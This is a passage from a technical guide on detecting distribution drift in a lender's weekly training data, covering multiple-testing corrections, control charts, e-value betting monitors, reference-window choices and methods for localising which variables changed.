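The package turns such scores into green, yellow and red alerts. If z followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm rate of 0.27%. Brugman and colleagues warn that the conditions for this hardly ever hold in practice, and that large values are usually more common than the normal distribution implies. They cite Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. This bound is so loose that guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% would require a limit of ten standard deviations.

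A short history makes the limits even less reliable. When popmon uses a rolling reference, it compares each period with the previous ten by default. Even if the values are normally distributed, ten are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, and a limit of three standard deviations would give false alarms about 1.9% of the time.

Ranking avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The lender computes D for each of 52 past batches against the same reference and counts how many of these values are at least as large as the new batch's. If that count is b, the p-value is (b + 1) / 53, as in the permutation test. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/53, or 1.9%, even if the new batch is far outside anything the lender has seen. A false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 past batches, or almost two years of weekly deliveries.

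The past batches must also be comparable with the new one. Smaller batches have larger values of D by chance, so the lender should compare batches of similar size or draw equal samples from them. Seasonal patterns also make comparison harder, because a year of history contains only four or five September batches to compare with a new one.

Comparing new data with a history of real batches can reduce unnecessary alarms, because the history includes ordinary variation between weeks. In a case study at a large technology company, the method by Shankar and colleagues, which compares new data with several earlier days, had on average 2.1 times the precision of an earlier method. Precision is the share of alarms that indicate a real problem. But if a faulty join affected every past batch, the lender would treat its effects as normal.

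### Testing many variables at once

Suppose the lender expands its table to 50 variables and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

The 50 variables also form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Testing every pair at the same level would produce about 61 false alarms per unchanged batch. Testing just the original six variables and their fifteen pairs would produce about one.

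With the Bonferroni correction, described earlier for random projections, the cut-off becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how the variables depend on each other.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never raises fewer alarms. The lender sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.05/50, 0.05/49, 0.05/48 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It flags every variable before that point.

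The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position i with i × 0.05/50, finds the last one at or below its limit, and flags that variable and all those before it. The table shows how the three corrections treat the six smallest of 50 p-values when all the others are above 0.05.

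| Position | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00080 | 0.00100 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.00103 | 0.00100 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.00420 | 0.00100 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.00480 | 0.00100 | 0.00109 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.03000 | 0.00100 | 0.00111 | 0.006 |

Bonferroni flags two variables, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The fourth p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the method still flags that variable because the fifth p-value is below its limit.

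If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps the chance of any alarm at or below 5%. When some variables have changed, it detects more of them but allows some false alarms into the list. That is often worthwhile if an engineer will investigate each flagged variable, but not if each alarm automatically blocks a delivery. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. A version that works under any dependence divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, which removes much of the gain in detection.

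All these corrections reduce power. In the earlier test on employment status, a two-point rise in the share of applicants who are not employed triggered an alarm about 93% of the time. This falls to about 57% with a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, and to about 26% with a correction for 1,225. To have 80% power with 50 tests, the lender would need a rise of about 2.4 points instead of 1.6, or a little over twice as many rows in each sample to detect the 1.6-point rise.

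Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduces both false alarms and detection, but the published false alarm counts for KS, MMD and a third method are the same with and without it. The paper gives the corrected cut-off for 14 variables as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

Strict cut-offs also require more shuffles or more past batches. A Bonferroni correction for 1,225 permutation tests needs at least 24,499 shuffles per test. Ranking each of 50 variables against past batches would need 999 of them, or 19 years of weekly deliveries.

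A more practical method is to combine the variables before setting the threshold. For each past batch, the lender divides every variable's distance by its usual size and records the largest result. It then ranks the new batch's largest result among the past ones. A 1% false alarm rate requires only 99 past batches. The same method works with shuffles of whole rows. It loses less power than the Bonferroni correction when many variables carry nearly the same information.

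The lender can also run fewer tests. It might test the 50 single variables and ten relationships that matter to the model, then examine the other pairs only after an alarm. These corrections cover only the tests on one batch, so false alarms still accumulate when the lender repeats the tests every week.

### Drift scores and model performance

Even a large shift may do no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables, on data that differ from the examples it learned from. In one case, the paper used census data on men as the original population and data on women as the new one. The variables shifted substantially, but the accuracy of income predictions rose by 9.5 percentage points, probably because income was easier to predict for the women in that data.

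The paper classifies a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise would explain. For N labelled rows in each set, the limit at the 95% level is √(ln 20 / N), or 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 rows. The limit has the same problem as a p-value because it depends on sample size, falling to 1.7 points for 10,000 rows and 0.17 points for a million. The lender should instead decide how large a loss matters and add a sampling margin to that.

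Harm can also occur without any shift in the applicants. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions, points out that tests on the input variables don't detect a change in only the relation between inputs and outcome. If a recession made the same kinds of borrowers default more often, the lender's tests on income, debt, age, employment and branch could all pass.

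*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) states, drawing on earlier research, that neither the source nor the size of a shift shows whether a team needs to intervene. The study included seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants in six of the seven sessions tracked summaries of their models' predictions, but participants in only four mentioned tracking real outcomes. In some cases the system's own actions hid the outcomes, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

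In their later paper on model testing, Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between drift scores and performance loss as weak. They cite this study of practitioners and another based on interviews, so the claim rests on what engineers reported rather than on a measured correlation.

*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) compared drift scores with prediction errors on three data sets. Changes in the scores were not associated with changes in performance. On one day, the KS distance between a model's predictions in training and in production was 0.065, with no meaningful loss of performance. These results show that shifts can be harmless. They are weak evidence against using drift scores as warnings, because performance was very stable throughout the period and the study had little chance of finding a score that predicted a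 decline.

A simulation by Leest and colleagues gives clearer evidence because they added five faults to twelve weeks of data from the music-streaming service and measured how much repairing each one would improve the model. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved the model little. Repairing a change in how the pipeline recorded payment types would have helped more. In week 12, repairing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1-score. Performance also fell sharply in week 8 because the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled, which was unrelated to the added faults. The lender should therefore use drift scores to decide what to investigate, not to estimate harm.

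When repayment labels are not yet available, the lender can look for signs of harm in the model's predictions. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one such test, Detectron, which trains a second model to agree with the existing one on familiar data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new rows. Unusually frequent disagreement suggests that the earlier data do not determine the right predictions for the new rows, so the existing model may be unreliable on them. Without labels, the test cannot show which model is right or reveal a change in how borrowers repay.

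### Retraining with and without the batch

Once labels are available, the lender can measure the effect of a batch directly:

1. Train one model on the existing training set and another on the same set plus the new batch, using the same settings.
2. Test both on the same labelled loans, which must not appear in either training set.
3. Count the loans on which only one of the models is right.
4. Repeat with several random seeds, and compare the difference with the effect of adding ordinary accepted batches.

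Suppose the test set has 10,000 loans. The old model is right and the new one wrong on 120 of them, and the reverse is true on 80. The new model makes 40 more errors, which lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error is about √(120 + 80), or 14 loans, so the loss is probably real. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. If the lender tolerates a loss of up to 0.5 points, it can't yet tell whether this one is acceptable, so it should test more loans.

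The choice of test loans can determine the result. After genuine drift, old loans favour the old model even if the new one is better for current applicants. If someone has altered the new batch, a model that learned the false pattern will score well on loans from that batch. The lender should test on recent loans that it has checked against original documents. It should also report results for important groups separately, because the average can stay the same while the model does much worse on applicants without a job.

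A batch of 10,000 rows in a training set of a million may have no measurable effect, although a year of similar batches would. The lender can make the check more sensitive by adding the batch to a smaller training set, such as the 10,000 reference rows. This exaggerates the batch's immediate effect but shows its direction.

The lender then has to weigh the effect of the shift against the cost of acting. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) scores drift detectors in a similar way. A correct alarm adds the improvement in F1-score from retraining, a missed shift subtracts the same amount, and a needless alarm subtracts a fixed penalty. A lender could measure these in money instead, comparing the expected cost of bad loans with the cost of investigating and delaying a batch.

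The table below applies these rules to income, with 10,000 rows on each side and a tolerance of 0.05. "Loss" means a drop in accuracy larger than the lender tolerates.

| Observed D | Result of retraining check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.020 (within tolerance) | No loss | Accept the batch |
| Up to 0.020 | Loss | Hold the batch; check the other variables, the labels and the dependence between them |
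| 0.020 to 0.080 (probably real, but may be within tolerance) | No loss | Accept the batch and record the shift |
| 0.020 to 0.080 | Loss, or result unclear | Hold the batch; test more rows and look for the cause |
| Above 0.080 (beyond tolerance) | No loss | Find the cause before accepting the batch |
| Above 0.080 | Loss | Keep the batch out of training until the cause is known |
| Any, before labels arrive | Not yet possible | Accept provisionally if D is up to 0.020; otherwise hold the batch |
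| Any, with a confirmed fault or tampering | Any | Repair or remove the affected rows |

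## Monitoring batch after batch

A 5% false alarm rate may be acceptable for one batch, but the lender tests a new batch every week. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93.

On average, each variable would cause 2.6 needless investigations a year. If the lender uses the same 10,000 reference rows every week, the tests are not independent and false alarms come in clusters. For the share of applicants who are not employed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 63%, though the average is still 2.6. If the reference share is two standard deviations off by chance, about 22% of unchanged batches raise an alarm.

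*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how repeated testing affects systems in which one language model grades another's answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one data set and 67% of those from another.

A Bonferroni correction for 52 weeks would lower the cut-off to about 0.001. But the lender would have to fix the number of tests in advance and would still be testing each week separately, so a small shift could last for months without triggering an alarm.

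### Control charts

Factories have long combined repeated checks using control charts, which plot one number per batch and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. The limits on a Shewhart chart are usually three standard deviations either side of a target. If the true share of applicants who are not employed is 20%, the share in a batch of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so the limits are 18.8% and 21.2%. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calculates that such a chart gives one false alarm every 370 points on average, or one every seven years if batches are weekly.

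The average run length is the average number of batches before an alarm. According to documentation from the software company SAS, it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The Shewhart chart's average run length is long when nothing has changed, but it is also long after a small shift. A lasting rise of 0.4 points would take 44 weeks to detect on average, because each weekly batch has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit.

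An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart reacts sooner by carrying information forward. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2025) gives the formula:

EWMAₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)EWMAₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the new value and λ is the weight it receives. With λ = 0.2, the average varies only a third as much as single batches do, so a lasting shift is easier to see.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations from the target. For rises, the recursion is

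Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

where zₜ is the batch's deviation from the target in standard deviations. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps S near zero while nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the chart should detect, which gives the shortest delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time to a false alarm. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, the lender would use k = 0.5. With h = 4, a run might look like this:

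| Week | Share not employed | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.8% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 20.6% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 20.2% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 20.8% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 20.7% | 1.75 | 4.25 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 7, although no batch comes near the Shewhart limit of 21.2%. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection:

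| Chart | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a 0.4-point rise | Average weeks to detect a 1.2-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, three standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM for rises, h = 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM for rises, h = 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

Adding a second CUSUM to detect falls halves the average time to a false alarm.

These figures assume that the lender knows the target exactly. If it took the target from a single reference set of 10,000 rows, the typical error would be 0.4 points, the same size as the shift it wants to detect, and the CUSUM would add that error to its total every week. Averaging 52 past batches reduces the typical error to 0.055 points. Even then, a target 0.055 points too low would cut the average time to a false alarm from 335 weeks to about 140. The lender should also calculate the standard deviation from past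 batches, since real batches often vary more than random samples would.

The lender can chart a distance such as D or MMD in the same way, after standardising it against past batches. The standardised distance rarely follows a normal distribution, so the lender should choose h by simulation.

A low false alarm rate means little unless we also know how long the test takes to detect a real shift. In Singh's 30-day simulation, MMD raised almost no false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts in age. *Who Drifted* reports a similar problem with Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM. After calibration, Page–Hinkley kept false alarms at the intended level but missed a subtle change that a betting-based method detected.

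### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, chooses how much history to keep. It stores recent values in a window and repeats three steps:

1. Add the newest value.
2. Compare the averages of the older and newer parts at every place where the window could be split.
3. If any two averages differ by more than a threshold, discard the oldest values and check again.

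The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, and the split shows roughly when the change began. For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with m = n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of rows in the two parts, n is their total, and δ controls false alarms. For ten older and ten newer batches and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 1.3 percentage points. An ordinary test on the same rows would need a gap of only 0.35 points. The difference is the price of checking every split without assuming anything about the distribution beyond its range.

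ADWIN monitors one number, such as a share or an error rate, so it can't replace a test of the joint distribution. It also discards its old baseline after a change, so it can follow a slow drift without showing how far the data have moved in total.

### Turning weekly p-values into bets

Control charts allow for an eventual false alarm, but some newer tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however long monitoring continues. These tests can be understood through a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets every week that the batch has changed. If the bets don't favor the gambler when nothing has changed, the gambler is unlikely to get rich without a change, so a large gain is evidence of one.

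The factor by which one bet multiplies the wealth is an e-value. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative number whose average, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Ville's inequality, proved by Jean Ville in 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the lender raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. This limit holds however often the lender checks and whenever it stops.

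*E-values* (2019) gives a family of formulas that turn p-values into e-values. One of them is

e = 0.5 / √p.

If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average of this expression is exactly 1. The bet gains when p is below 0.25 and loses otherwise. Multiplying seven weekly bets might give:

| Week | p-value | Bet, 0.5/√p | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
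| 3 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 9.59 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 21.4 |

The wealth passes 20 in week 7. A weekly test at the 5% level would have raised an alarm in week 5, but it does not correct for repeated testing. The Bonferroni cut-off of 0.001 would not have raised one, because no single week is extreme enough.

The lender can combine the tests on several variables by averaging their wealths. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is still a valid e-value, however they depend on each other.

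The guarantee makes shifts harder to detect. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that converting between p-values and e-values loses a lot of evidence. With the formula above, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and a single week needs a p-value of 0.0006 to reach 20. Betting directly on the data avoids this conversion. *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (2026) does so with a built-in tolerance. For each pair of new and reference rows, the test computes a score whose average is at most the tolerance when the shift is acceptable, then bets that the score will exceed the tolerance. For small effects, the paper estimates that the test needs about 1.75 times as many pairs as a one-off test, plus a quarter of each sample to choose the score.

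The betting strategy affects how quickly the test detects a shift, but not the test's validity. In one simulation in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (2026), two strategies needed 37.7 and 52.8 pairs on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The added delay from using a betting monitor can be modest in practice. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that one raised no false alarms on its test streams and took about 20% longer to detect changes.

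### Changes that come late

A single stake works poorly if the change comes after a long quiet period. While nothing has changed, the bet 0.5/√p typically loses about 18% of the wealth each week, so after a year the lender's 1 euro would have shrunk to about 0.00004. If every later batch gave a p-value of 0.01, the wealth would take nine weeks to reach 20, instead of two at the start.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a remedy, the e-detector, which stakes a fresh euro every period. The total is

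Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × eₜ.

With an alarm limit of 520, the average time to a false alarm is at least 520 weeks, or about ten years. Even if M started at zero, four weekly p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise it to 5, 30, 155 and then 780, so the alarm would come by the fourth week however long the quiet period had lasted.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Ville's inequality, because a method with a long average run length can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger guarantee by dividing a single stake among all possible start times. The extra delay then grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth. In their experiments, when a shift followed 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, their method detected it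 two to five times faster than earlier methods.

The lender also has to restart monitoring after each alarm, and a guarantee about the first false alarm does not automatically cover later ones. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) describes a version that controls the timing of every successive false alarm.

### When the reference breaks the guarantee

The multiplication is valid only if each p-value is valid given the past. Under the null hypothesis, next week's p-value must have at most a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, whatever the earlier p-values were. Using the same reference sample every week breaks this condition.

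Suppose the reference share of applicants who are not employed is too low by two standard deviations. Unchanged batches then tend to look high compared with the reference, so their p-values tend to be small, and the wealth typically passes 20 in about nine weeks. For a reference set the same size as a batch, an error of about 1.4 standard deviations is enough for the wealth to grow in the long run. About 16% of reference sets have an error at least that large, so the lender's false alarm rate would eventually be well above 5%.

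The simplest solution is to use new reference rows every week. The lender's 990,000 older rows could supply 99 separate sets of 10,000, provided that those rows all came from one distribution. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, instead correct for the repeated use. They rank each new value among n fixed reference values and calculate the chance of each rank given the earlier ranks. For the new value number t, the chance of rank j is

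(1 + number of earlier new values with rank j) / (n + t).

With nine reference values there are ten possible ranks, so the first new value has a 1/10 chance of ranking highest. If it does, the next new value has a 2/11 chance of also exceeding all nine reference values, because those values may happen to be low. Setting the betting odds from these probabilities restores the guarantee. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed reference sample limits the power of every test that makes no assumption about the distribution, however long monitoring continues.

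Liu and colleagues use a more cautious correction that reduces each bet's payoff to allow for possible error in the reference. With 10,000 reference rows, the error in the cumulative distribution is at most 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so smaller shifts in the average rank produce no gain.

A conformal martingale uses no fixed reference. It ranks each new row by some score among all the rows seen so far, turns the rank into a p-value, and bets on it. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) states the result behind this method: if the rows are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, and therefore valid given the past. An open-source package described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) implements the method.

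The growing comparison set creates a different weakness, because rows that arrive after a change enter the set and later rows begin to look normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that conformal martingales did not detect a harmful shift that was present from the start. When a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10% came slightly later, only a small fraction of runs detected it. Detection also depends on the score. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a change that leaves the p-values uniform, so no conformal martingale that uses them can detect it.

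Real data can also break the assumption of exchangeability. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal martingale to control updates to forecasting models on five real data sets, including electricity, traffic and weather. The martingale raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs on data without added errors, whereas the guarantee would allow about 7 such runs. Some of those alarms could reflect drift, but the whole system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. The monitor alone did so in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable scores, so the forecasting system's own adjustments produced scores that violated the assumption. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors did not help.

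The alarms also did harm because the system responded to them automatically. At one point on the weather data, this response made the forecasting error about twelve times as large as it was without the monitor. Before relying on an always-valid test, the lender should run it on past accepted batches in their original order. The lender also should not let an alarm alone trigger retraining.

### Fixed, growing and sliding references

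The reference data can stay fixed, grow with each accepted batch, or slide to include only recent batches. The choice matters most for slow drift. Suppose the share of applicants who are not employed rises by half a percentage point a week. A comparison with the previous batch has a 14% chance of raising an alarm at a significance level of 0.05. At the 0.001 level required for a year of weekly tests, the chance is under 1% a week, or about 15% over twenty weeks.

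Over those twenty weeks, the share rises by ten points. A comparison with the fixed starting reference would more likely than not raise an alarm by the fourth week, even at the stricter cut-off. A growing reference that began with 10,000 rows falls between the two. By week 20, its share has risen by 4.75 points, so the new batch differs from it by only 5.25 points.

A fixed reference also takes less computation, which is one reason Pullu and colleagues used one for their production table. But it goes out of date once the lender has accepted a real change in its applicants, because every later batch will differ from it. *What Changed?* resets the reference to recent data after an alarm, which stops the repeated alarms but removes the original point of comparison. The lender should keep the original reference and compare each proposed replacement with it. Otherwise five successive updates,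 each with an acceptable KS distance of 0.05, could add up to a distance of 0.25.

Some monitors instead adjust their threshold continuously, and so treat slow drift as normal. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that a monitor that tolerates all drift up to a certain speed can't detect faults at up to twice that speed, meaning that it catches them no more often than it raises false alarms. Suppose the monitor must accept any rise or fall of up to half a point a week. If the true share falls by half a point a week while a fault adds one point a week, the recorded share rises by half a point a week. Acceptable drift could produce the same rise, so no calculation on the recorded share can tell the two apart. To detect such a fault, or deliberate tampering that is equally gradual, the lender would need outside evidence, such as the original payslips.

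### What each window scheme cannot detect

Slow drift is hard to detect with a sliding reference because each step is small compared with the noise. Detectors that compare two windows miss some other changes even with unlimited data. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove exactly which ones, assuming unlimited rows at every moment and a distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Under these assumptions, a detector misses a change if and only if, in every pair of windows it compares, the distribution averaged over time is the same in both windows.

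For example, suppose the lender compares the latest four weeks with the previous four. The share of applicants who are not employed follows a four-week cycle of 18%, 20%, 22% and 20%, perhaps because of benefit payment dates. Any four consecutive weeks average 20%, so the two windows always have the same average. The table gives the general result for windows that move forward continuously and includes the earlier example of slow drift.

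| Reference | Difference visible after 20 weeks of slow drift | Changes it cannot detect even with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding, same length as the current window | 0.5 points | Cycles that repeat once per window length |
| Fixed | 10 points | Cycles that repeat once per current-window length and have the same average as the reference |
| Growing | 5.25 points | Changes within the initial reference, if later data stay constant at its average |

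In theory, the growing reference misses the fewest changes, but in practice it dilutes slow drift. The theorem covers only the choice of windows. A test that ignores dependence between variables would miss additional changes under any of the three schemes.

Hinder and colleagues checked the theorem with an MMD test on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, repeating each setting 500 times. The results matched the predictions with one exception. The test missed a periodic change when the fixed reference had 100 samples, but detected it in nearly every run when the reference had 150.

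Combining schemes helps because a change goes undetected only if every scheme misses it. If the lender compares five-week windows as well as four-week windows, both comparisons can miss a lasting cycle only if it repeats every four weeks and every five. A weekly series that repeats at both intervals must be constant. Adding a comparison with a fixed reference also makes slow drift visible. The combined tests need a shared limit on false alarms.

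Testing in batches can also miss changes that cancel out within a batch. If a fault lowered recorded incomes every Monday and raised them every Friday, the weekly distribution could stay the same. Hinder and colleagues note that detectors looking for any change inside a single window do not have the blind spots of schemes that compare two windows. The lender can add such a check by testing whether the distribution within a batch depends on the day.

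The same blindness can be useful when data follows a regular cycle. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows, the detector reacted to weekends, but with one-week windows, which all contained the same mix of days, it mainly picked out the leak. Windows of six and a half days did not work as well, which supports the explanation that the window has to match the cycle. The lender's weekly batches already filter out ordinary differences between weekdays in this way.

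### Expected change

Filtering out a yearly cycle in the same way would require windows a year long, which would delay detection too much. The lender can instead calculate a seasonal baseline from the same weeks in earlier years and chart each batch's difference from it. Suppose an average of 26% of applicants were not employed in five earlier September batches, and 27.5% are not employed in a new one. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.48 points, allowing for noise in both the batch and the baseline. That is 3.1 standard errors, which is enough to investigate, although the lender should widen the limit if Septembers normally differ from year to year.

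Baselines become harder to build when several conditions change at once. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) proposes a more general test. The user names a context, such as time of day or the mix of subgroups, that may change without causing an alarm. The test checks whether rows with the same context have the same distribution in the reference and the batch. Cobb and Van Looveren criticise the common alternative of making a detector less sensitive, because it then also misses the changes that matter.

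In the earlier example, 10% of city applicants and 40% of rural ones are not employed, and the overall share rises from 20% to 25% only because rural branches supply half the rows instead of a third. An ordinary permutation test raises an alarm. A context-aware test with branch location as the context takes these steps:

1. Estimate the chance that a row belongs to the batch, given its location. This is 5,000 / 8,333 = 60% for rural rows and 5,000 / 11,667 = 43% for city rows.
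2. Compute a distance between the reference and the batch among rows with the same location, and average it over the locations in the batch.
3. Assign every row at random to a mock reference or a mock batch, using the chances from step 1 instead of an even shuffle.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and compare the real distance with the mock ones.

About half the rows in the mock batches are also from rural branches, and about 25% of the applicants are not employed, so the real batch looks ordinary. If the share of rural-branch applicants who are not employed rose from 40% to 45%, the mock batches would not reproduce the difference, and the test would raise an alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren use a conditional version of MMD as the distance, so the context can also be a continuous variable such as time.

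The test can compare only contexts that occur in both sets, so the lender must separately examine a new branch type that has no reference rows. The estimated chances in step 1 must also be accurate, or the mock sets will have the wrong mix.

The choice of context also determines which faults the test will miss. If half of the city branches' files failed to arrive, the batch would contain too many rural rows, but a test with location as its context would not flag the new mix. The lender therefore still needs the separate check on how many rows each branch supplies, and should accept only changes in the mix that it has reason to expect.

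## Finding which variables and rows changed

A test on the joint distribution can show that a batch differs from the reference without showing where. To repair the batch, the lender needs to know which variables changed, in which rows and since when. Researchers call this step localisation.

### Why the smallest p-value can mislead

Testing each variable separately and picking the one with the smallest p-value can identify the wrong variable, because a change in one variable carries over to others that depend on it. Suppose a step in the pipeline records everyone with an income below 12,000 as not employed, and a faulty tax deduction moves 200 incomes from just above that limit to just below it. Ignoring sampling noise, the KS distance for income is 0.02, with a p-value of 0.04. The share of applicants recorded as not employed rises from 20% to 22%, with a p-value of 0.0005. After a Bonferroni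 correction for six variables, the cut-off is 0.008, so the lender would flag only employment status, although the fault is in the incomes.

A change in how variables depend on each other may not show in any single variable. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) describes such a change between two measurements. Separate control charts still take about 370 observations to raise an alarm, the same as when nothing has changed. The paper's formulas imply that a joint chart would take about two. The shuffled debts are another example of this kind of change.

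### Splitting an unusual row into parts

Factories faced this problem long before machine learning did. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, call finding the cause of a joint alarm the most challenging problem in their field. The alarm usually comes from Hotelling's T-squared, a measure of how far a row lies from the average that takes correlations into account. For two variables a and b, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with correlation r,

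T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose income and debt are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6 in the reference data, and an applicant's income is 1.5 standard deviations above average while their debt is 1.5 below. Each value alone is ordinary, since about 13% of applicants are at least that far from the average. But T² is 7.2 / 0.64 = 11.25, and only about 36 in 10,000 unchanged rows reach that value.

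Mason, Tracy and Young showed in 1995 how to divide T² into independent parts. For this row, the calculation is:

1. Square the income value: 1.5² = 2.25. This is the part from income alone.
2. Predict debt from income: 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 standard deviations above average.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual debt: −1.5 − 0.9 = −2.4.
4. Divide by the usual size of the prediction error, √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, which gives −3.
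5. Square the result: 9. This is the part from debt given income.

The two parts add up to 11.25. Only the second exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for each part, so the income is unremarkable, but the debt is far too low for someone with that income. The second part is a regression error, and *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals* (1997) uses this connection to regression to interpret alarms.

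Starting with debt instead gives 2.25 for debt alone and 9 for income given debt. So the decomposition shows that the two values do not fit together, but not which one is wrong. Bersimis and colleagues point out that the decomposition is not unique. Six variables can be put in 720 orders, which produce 192 different parts. The lender could compute just twelve of these: each variable alone, and each variable given all the others.

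Other ways to split T² lead to the same ambiguity. Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums of the variables. Here they are the sum and the difference of income and debt, and the difference accounts for all of the 11.25. Bersimis and colleagues warn that principal components do not always have a physical meaning, though this difference does. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) calculates each variable's contribution to T² and sets a separate limit for it, based on how that contribution varies in normal operation. By the same rule, income and debt would contribute 5.625 each.

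T² can also compare the means of whole batches. *Comparison of Off-the-Shelf Methods and a Hotelling Multidimensional Approximation for Data Drift* (Navarro-Cerdán, Ortiz Castelló and Millán Escrivá, 2024) uses it this way and reports each variable's importance as a percentage. This test detects changes in the mean, so it would miss the shuffled debts.

### Testing each variable given the others

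Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, extend the idea of a conditional part from single rows to whole data sets. For each variable, their null hypothesis is that its distribution given all the other variables has not changed. They had sensor networks in mind, where an attacker who controls one sensor can replay yesterday's readings. This preserves that sensor's marginal distribution but breaks its relationship with the other sensors. They simulate the attack by shuffling the sensor's column, which is what the lender's faulty join does to part of the debt column.

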